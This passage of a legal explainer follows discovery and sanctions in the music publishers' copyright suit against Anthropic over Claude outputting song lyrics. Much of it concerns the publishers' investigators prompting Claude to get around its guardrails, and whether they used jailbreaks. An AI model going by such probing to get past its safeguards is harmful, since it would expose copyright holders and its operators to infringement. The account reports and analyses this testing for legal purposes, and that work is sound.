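She also found that Latham had not followed Judge Lee's rule. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Judge Eumi K. Lee* (2024) allows lawyers to use AI, but any filing with AI-generated content must include a certificate that the lead trial lawyer has "personally verified" its accuracy. Lawyers must also keep a record of their prompts. Anthropic had filed no certificate, and van Keulen found that the verification had not happened either. Such a failure is grounds for sanctions. The rule evidently covers more than legal research or argument, since Latham had used Claude only to format citations.

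Van Keulen struck paragraph 9 and left the rest of the declaration in place. She added that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, and that this was a factor in her conclusion. She imposed no fine, though at the hearing she had told the publishers they could file a separate motion for sanctions.

### The comparison with Kohls v. Ellison

The expert in *Kohls* fared much worse. Minnesota had restricted the use of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to influence elections, and the state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. Hancock had asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft paragraphs from his bullet points. According to the law firm Dechert's summary of his explanation (2024), he had left "[cite]" in the text as a reminder to himself, and the model produced citations. Two of the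 cited articles did not exist, and a third citation gave the wrong authors for a real article.

Judge Laura Provinzino found Hancock's explanation plausible and accepted that his mistake was innocent, but she still excluded the entire declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. She wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion* that the fake citations shattered "his credibility with this Court". She was particularly troubled that Hancock normally checked the citations in his academic articles with reference software but had not done so for a statement made under penalty of perjury.

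Van Keulen's distinction between the cases is sound. Hancock had let a model supply sources he never looked up, while Latham had a source and asked a model to write down its details. But Provinzino refused to accept false statements in an expert's sworn declaration, "innocent or not", even if the points they supported were true. Van Keulen could have excluded Chen's whole declaration on that broader reasoning. One district judge's ruling does not bind another, so she was free to be more lenient.

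By 2026 many US judges had written rules for such errors, most of which put the responsibility on whoever signs or files the document. Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) lists federal judges in California, New York and Pennsylvania who require lawyers or parties to certify that they have checked AI-generated material. Van Keulen's standing order did not mention AI in May 2025. It now treats a signature on a filing as confirmation that the signer has personally checked any AI-generated content, and makes the signer responsible for hallucinations and the resulting sanctions. Judge Lee's rule remains almost unchanged in the court's *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Judge Eumi K. Lee* (2026). *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises taking the same care with experts' statements as with lawyers' briefs. The errors have continued despite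 the penalties. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* includes a report of a Connecticut judge who warned that stopping them might take an "eye-catching sanction".

### How much the error mattered

The false citation probably had little effect on the sample size. At the hearing, Chen had accepted a range of 10% to 50%, the same range given in the real article. The judge's margin of about 11.3% falls within that range, so a correct footnote would have supported both her figure and Anthropic's.

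Striking paragraph 9 also removed nothing the judge needed for the calculation. She took the agreed prevalence of 0.006% partly from paragraph 12, which she did not strike. That paragraph repeats the claim that a 25% margin is "statistically accepted".

The damage to Chen's credibility could have mattered more. Both experts accepted margins from 10% to 25%, which correspond to samples of about 6.4 million down to one million records. A margin in the middle, 17.5%, would have required about 2.1 million. Van Keulen chose five million, towards the more burdensome end for Anthropic, and the false citation may have pushed her in that direction. At most, it added about four million records to the sample. The actual effect was probably smaller, because Law360 reports that she already considered 25% likely "too large" at the hearing, when she had heard the accusation but did not yet have Latham's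 explanation.

Eight weeks after the order, on 18 July 2025, the court admitted Louis Tompros of the law firm WilmerHale to represent Anthropic alongside Latham. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic beefs up legal team ahead of showdown with Universal Music Group* notes that a day earlier, a San Francisco judge had allowed book authors to sue the company as a class.

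## Disputes over training data and the publishers' own tests of Claude

The publishers wanted the files that would show what Anthropic had trained Claude on, and Anthropic wanted the records of the publishers' own tests, including the times their investigators had asked Claude for lyrics and failed to get them. Magistrate Judge van Keulen spent much of 2025 deciding how much of this material each side could see.

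### Two datasets for lawyers only

The publishers also challenged the "Attorneys' Eyes Only" label on two of Anthropic's training datasets. In the order of 23 May 2025, van Keulen let Anthropic keep the label, because a company's choice of training data is competitively sensitive unless the company has already made it public.

The secret seems to have been Anthropic's use of the datasets more than their contents. Anthropic told the judge that it had "never publicly disclosed using either dataset to train Claude". The publishers cited a 2021 article and statements by Anthropic's competitors, so other companies may well have used the same datasets openly. Van Keulen found that none of this contradicted Anthropic, since the article was older than Claude and the competitors were describing their own products. Her order does not name the datasets.

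### BitTorrent and the pirated books

In the summer of 2025 the publishers asked for documents about Anthropic's use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download books that contained their songs. People who download a file through BitTorrent usually upload pieces of it to others at the same time, so they may be distributing the work as well as copying it. The downloads had become known through *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the book authors' lawsuit, and the publishers had asked Judge Lee for permission to add a claim about them.

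On 8 September, Van Keulen granted part of the request and deferred the rest in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Deferring in Part Discovery Dispute* (2025). She gave Anthropic three days to hand over its unredacted *Bartz* briefs on class certification and summary judgment, along with the text and metadata of its files from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. The publishers could use those files to check which of their songs were in the pirated books.

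She put off the rest of the request, which covered every document and message about Anthropic's use of BitTorrent or its decision to use it. The publishers had offered to accept only the BitTorrent material Anthropic had produced in *Bartz*, but she put that off too. The material's relevance depended on whether the piracy claim would become part of the case, which was for Judge Lee to decide.

Anthropic argued that the publishers were trying to turn their lawsuit into "Bartz II", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fights to Shield CEO, Piracy Data in AI Copyright Suit* (2025). Anthropic had recently settled *Bartz*, a case brought by authors, for $1.5 billion. In a filing opposing a longer schedule, Anthropic (2025) pointed out that the publishers had rewritten their complaint in April without mentioning piracy and then waited another four months. It also cited an earlier filing that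 had distinguished the lyrics case from *Bartz* by its "different sources of data", such as YouTube, licensed lyric sites and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

When Judge Lee refused the new claim in October, the deferred request lost its basis. The publishers instead brought the claim in their second suit, which Law360 describes as covering "newly discovered" infringement of sheet music and songbooks.

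### The dataset with the publishers' lyrics

Another request, number 89, concerned a dataset that contained the lyrics of the 500 songs then in the suit. The public copy of Magistrate Judge van Keulen's *Order re Discovery Disputes; Setting Hearing* (4 December 2025) omits the dataset's name and the number of other songs in it. She agreed to seal those details because disclosing them could harm Anthropic. The exact wording of the request is also secret, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen orders Anthropic to produce RFP 89*.

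The redactions make it hard to tell what the dataset was for. In its response, Anthropic calls it an "external dataset or hash corpus". A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and a program can use a collection of hashes to recognise text it has already processed. The dataset might therefore have been part of Claude's guardrails rather than training data.

By this point the two sides nearly agreed that Anthropic should produce the lyrics and metadata for the 500 songs, and a list of the other songs. But Anthropic wanted the publishers to promise first that they would not use the list outside this lawsuit. Van Keulen refused to require the promise. The protective order already limited the use of highly confidential material to this case, and she said she "shudders to think" what would happen if parties negotiated a special promise for every disputed request.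 She gave Anthropic five business days to produce the material.

Anthropic's worry is understandable, because a list of songs in one of its datasets would help anyone deciding what to sue over. Less than eight weeks later, the publishers filed their second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, but nothing in the public record shows that they used the list to choose those songs. Van Keulen deferred a broader motion about using evidence from this case in other lawsuits.

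### The prompts that failed

By May 2025 the publishers had given Anthropic about 4,659 prompt-output pairs from their investigation, which were the ones they had relied on in their complaint and other filings. Anthropic wanted the rest, which presumably included the prompts that had produced no lyrics. It also wanted the account used for each prompt, the time it was sent, any system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's answers are).

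The missing prompts matter because the answers alone would not show a jury how often Claude produced lyrics. Suppose the publishers present 50 answers full of lyrics. If their investigators typed 50 prompts, Claude produced lyrics every time, and its guardrails blocked none of them. If they typed 5,000, Claude produced lyrics 1% of the time. In that case, if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a user who tried ten times would have only about a 10% chance of getting any lyrics, and would need 69 attempts to have an even chance.

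The 5,000 attempts would still need explanation. If 4,900 were strange requests designed to probe the guardrails and the other 100 were ordinary questions that produced all 50 answers, the success rate for ordinary questions would be 50%. The total alone can therefore mislead in either direction, and the wording of the failed prompts matters too.

The failures could also affect fair use. *Should Anthropic get discovery of Concord Music's investigatory prompts and outputs* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, compares the dispute with *Authors Guild v. Google*, which concerned Google's search engine for scanned books. The court there took into account that people could not piece together a useful substitute for a book from Google's snippets, even after long effort. Anthropic could make a similar argument if the publishers' investigators had needed thousands of attempts. The post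 adds that effective guardrails would be evidence against wilful infringement. US law sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per song, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 499 songs, a finding of wilfulness would raise the maximum from about $15 million to about $75 million.

### Tremblay, Sanmina and the refusal in May

The publishers said that the undisclosed prompts were work product, which the law divides into two kinds. Fact work product is information gathered for a lawsuit, and an opponent can sometimes get it by showing a substantial need. Opinion work product contains a lawyer's thinking, and opponents can almost never get it.

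In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by book authors, a district judge ruled in August 2024 that their lawyers' prompts to ChatGPT were opinion work product because they contained the lawyers' ideas "about how to interrogate ChatGPT". The ruling overturned the decision of a magistrate judge, who had treated the failed tests as facts and found that the authors had waived protection for them. Van Keulen followed *Tremblay* in treating prompts as opinion work product, and noted that Anthropic had barely contested the point.

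The harder question was waiver. A party that uses some of its protected material against an opponent waives protection for the part that would help the opponent respond. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *United States v. Sanmina* (2020) that such a waiver must be "closely tailored" to the opponent's needs, so a court orders only enough disclosure to correct the unfair advantage.

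Van Keulen applied this in her order of 23 May and found a limited waiver for the pairs the publishers had relied on, which Anthropic already had. She refused to extend the waiver to any others. The publishers had so far cited their prompts only as examples of infringement, and it was not yet clear how they would try to prove that getting lyrics from Claude was easy or that infringement was massive. One of Anthropic's requests covered every prompt the publishers had entered for any purpose. She called the requests overbroad but left Anthropic free to ask later for specific facts behind specific claims.

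### The order to show cause

By October van Keulen had five joint submissions before her, and Anthropic had told her that another eight were coming. On 5 October, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order to Show Cause re Discovery Disputes at In-Person Hearing* (2025), she wrote that the parties had "lost sight of the proportionality mandate of Rule 26". She ordered the lawyers responsible for discovery to come to court on 10 October and explain why she should not sanction both sides.

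The judge required the lawyers to have full authority to compromise and to be ready to stay all day, negotiating and reporting back to her until they had settled everything. She also barred the parties from raising new disputes until then. If they reached agreement by 4 p.m. the day before the session, she would postpone the question of sanctions.

The pressure had little lasting effect. The parties filed three more disputes on 19 November, and in December van Keulen complained that they "do not hesitate to inundate the Court".

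### Counts without the prompts

The lawyers argued about the failed prompts again at the hearing on 10 October, and van Keulen ruled two days later. Concord Music Group and Anthropic quote much of the ruling in their joint statement of 31 October. The publishers had by then made clear that they would attack Claude's guardrails with two kinds of evidence: Anthropic's records, and lyrics their own investigators had obtained after Anthropic said the guardrails were in place. To answer any claim about how often the guardrails had failed, Anthropic had to be able to show how often they had worked.

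Van Keulen therefore found a "limited and narrow waiver" that covered numbers and not the prompts themselves. The publishers had to give some overall figures about their investigation and three counts for the random sample of five million records:

- how many of the pairs came from the publishers or their agents,
- how many of those produced song lyrics,
- and how many triggered the guardrails or failed to produce lyrics for some other reason.

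Van Keulen refused to make the publishers reveal their investigators' usernames and email addresses. Anthropic ran the service the investigators had used, so it could presumably have looked up everything typed from those accounts. She wrote that the names would give Anthropic "the key it needs to unlock the door" to the prompts. She also refused to let Anthropic question a company representative about the investigation.

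Anthropic then asked for the same three counts for the other set of about 15,000 records, which came from targeted searches for the songs in the suit. The publishers objected that the judge had not ordered this. They also said that the counts would be misleading because the records were not a representative sample, and that Anthropic could use them to work out what the publishers' lawyers had tried.

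The second worry had some basis. If the publishers reported that 600 of the 15,000 pairs were theirs, and Anthropic could match 560 of those with pairs it already had, it would know that the set contained 40 undisclosed ones. It could then look for accounts that had asked for one song in the suit after another, which would be much easier in 15,000 records than in five million.

The objection about sampling was correct but did not address Anthropic's main point. The publishers had refused to promise not to use these records against the guardrails, and Anthropic wanted to know how many of the records were the publishers' own tests. The publishers replied that they would rely only on the outside users' records from this set, because they had already produced their own copies of the tests they needed.

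Van Keulen sided with Anthropic in early November and ordered the same three counts. She also barred Anthropic from asking about the numbers in any deposition (pretrial questioning of a witness under oath), according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic*.

### The ruling of 18 December

The dispute came up a third time after the publishers said that their investigator and some of their staff would testify that they had obtained lyrics despite the guardrails, using prompts that "anyone could do". eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* gives the fullest account of the result.

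Counts were no longer enough to test that evidence. Anthropic's lawyers would need to compare the successful prompts with the failures and find out whether the investigators had used jailbreaks (tricks to get past a model's safeguards) or questions an ordinary user would ask. Van Keulen ordered the publishers to produce every prompt their investigators and client witnesses had used after the suit began, along with Claude's answers. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision*, this included prompts that lawyers had drafted and given to the witnesses. Prompts that only the lawyers had used stayed protected.

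She refused to make the publishers produce the remaining prompts from before the lawsuit. The publishers said they would use that investigation mainly to show that lyrics were easy to obtain and that Anthropic had infringed wilfully, not to argue about the guardrails. She thought the exact wording of the failed prompts would add little to knowing how many had failed. This is the least convincing part of the ruling, because how easy it was to get the lyrics surely depends on what the investigators had to type. Still, Anthropic had the successful prompts that the publishers relied on, and it would know how many others had failed.

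Van Keulen also found that the publishers had read her October order too narrowly. The two sides disagreed about how to count some answers, including ones in which Claude had apparently made up lyrics. She ordered separate counts for answers that contained lyrics, disputed answers, answers in which the guardrails had worked, and other harmless answers. The publishers had to provide these counts for both investigations and for the five-million-record sample.

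The waiver had grown as the publishers revealed more about how they would use their tests. Lawyers elsewhere noticed, and *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) advises companies to decide at the start whether they will ever use tests of an AI system as evidence. If they might, they should keep the failures and expect to hand them over.

### The deposition of Dario Amodei

Van Keulen also allowed the publishers to depose Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic had argued in the autumn that the publishers did not need to depose him because they planned to question other employees who knew more about the relevant facts. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that she limited the deposition to two and a half hours and allowed for a video call. The usual limit is seven hours.

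Concord Music Group and the other publishers quote Amodei in their summary judgment motion as testifying, probably in this deposition, that models should not output copyrighted content because it is "against the law to do so". The remark helps the publishers counter an argument that outputting lyrics is fair use. But Amodei is not a lawyer, and the quoted words concern what a model outputs, so they do little to show that training on lyrics is illegal.

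### The tests at summary judgment

The motion the publishers filed in March 2026 relies heavily on their own investigation of Claude. They say Claude responded to direct requests with exact or nearly exact copies of the lyrics to all 499 songs. Robert Leonard, a linguist they hired, compared the answers with the original lyrics and found that they overlapped almost word for word. The motion also cites dozens of less direct requests that led Claude to reproduce lyrics.

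The publishers cite earlier cases in which courts accepted copies made for a copyright owner's investigators, or performances given to them, as evidence of infringement. If Judge Lee accepts the publishers' theory of infringement, one successful prompt per song would be enough, however many others failed. The failure rate would still matter for wilfulness and damages, and perhaps for fair use.

Anthropic answers that the publishers' own agents prompted many of these outputs, and that those agents, not Anthropic, are therefore the direct infringers. The publishers reply that Anthropic chose the training material and built the system that copies it, and that blaming users would punish people for lyrics they never asked for. PayAuthors reports that the publishers also dispute Anthropic's account of its guardrails and say the company added them only after being sued.

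The outputs also bear on whether training was fair use. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case against another AI company, the authors had not shown that the models gave out infringing copies, and the judges ruled for the companies on training. The *Bartz* judge wrote that if users had received such copies, "this would be a different case". The publishers say their case is different because Claude did give users infringing copies. Their investigators' results show that Claude could give out lyrics, but the records of outside users are better evidence that it gave them to the public.

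In August the publishers also argued that Claude's outputs show Anthropic's motive for copying the lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). The outputs alone are weak evidence of motive, since a model can memorise text that its developer collected for some other reason. The publishers say that Anthropic's internal records also show that it wanted Claude to answer requests for lyrics, but much of that evidence is blacked out in the March version of their motion.

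Judge Lee had trouble sorting all this into categories. The publishers' motion separates direct requests for lyrics, other prompts that led Claude to produce them, and "new" lyrics that Claude based on existing songs. The answer on fair use could differ between these groups, and a copy made for an investigator may not count the same as one made for a stranger. Law360 reported that she asked how to "slice and dice" the case at the hearing on 21 October 2026, and that nine days later her "overarching concern" was the lack of clear answers about these categories.
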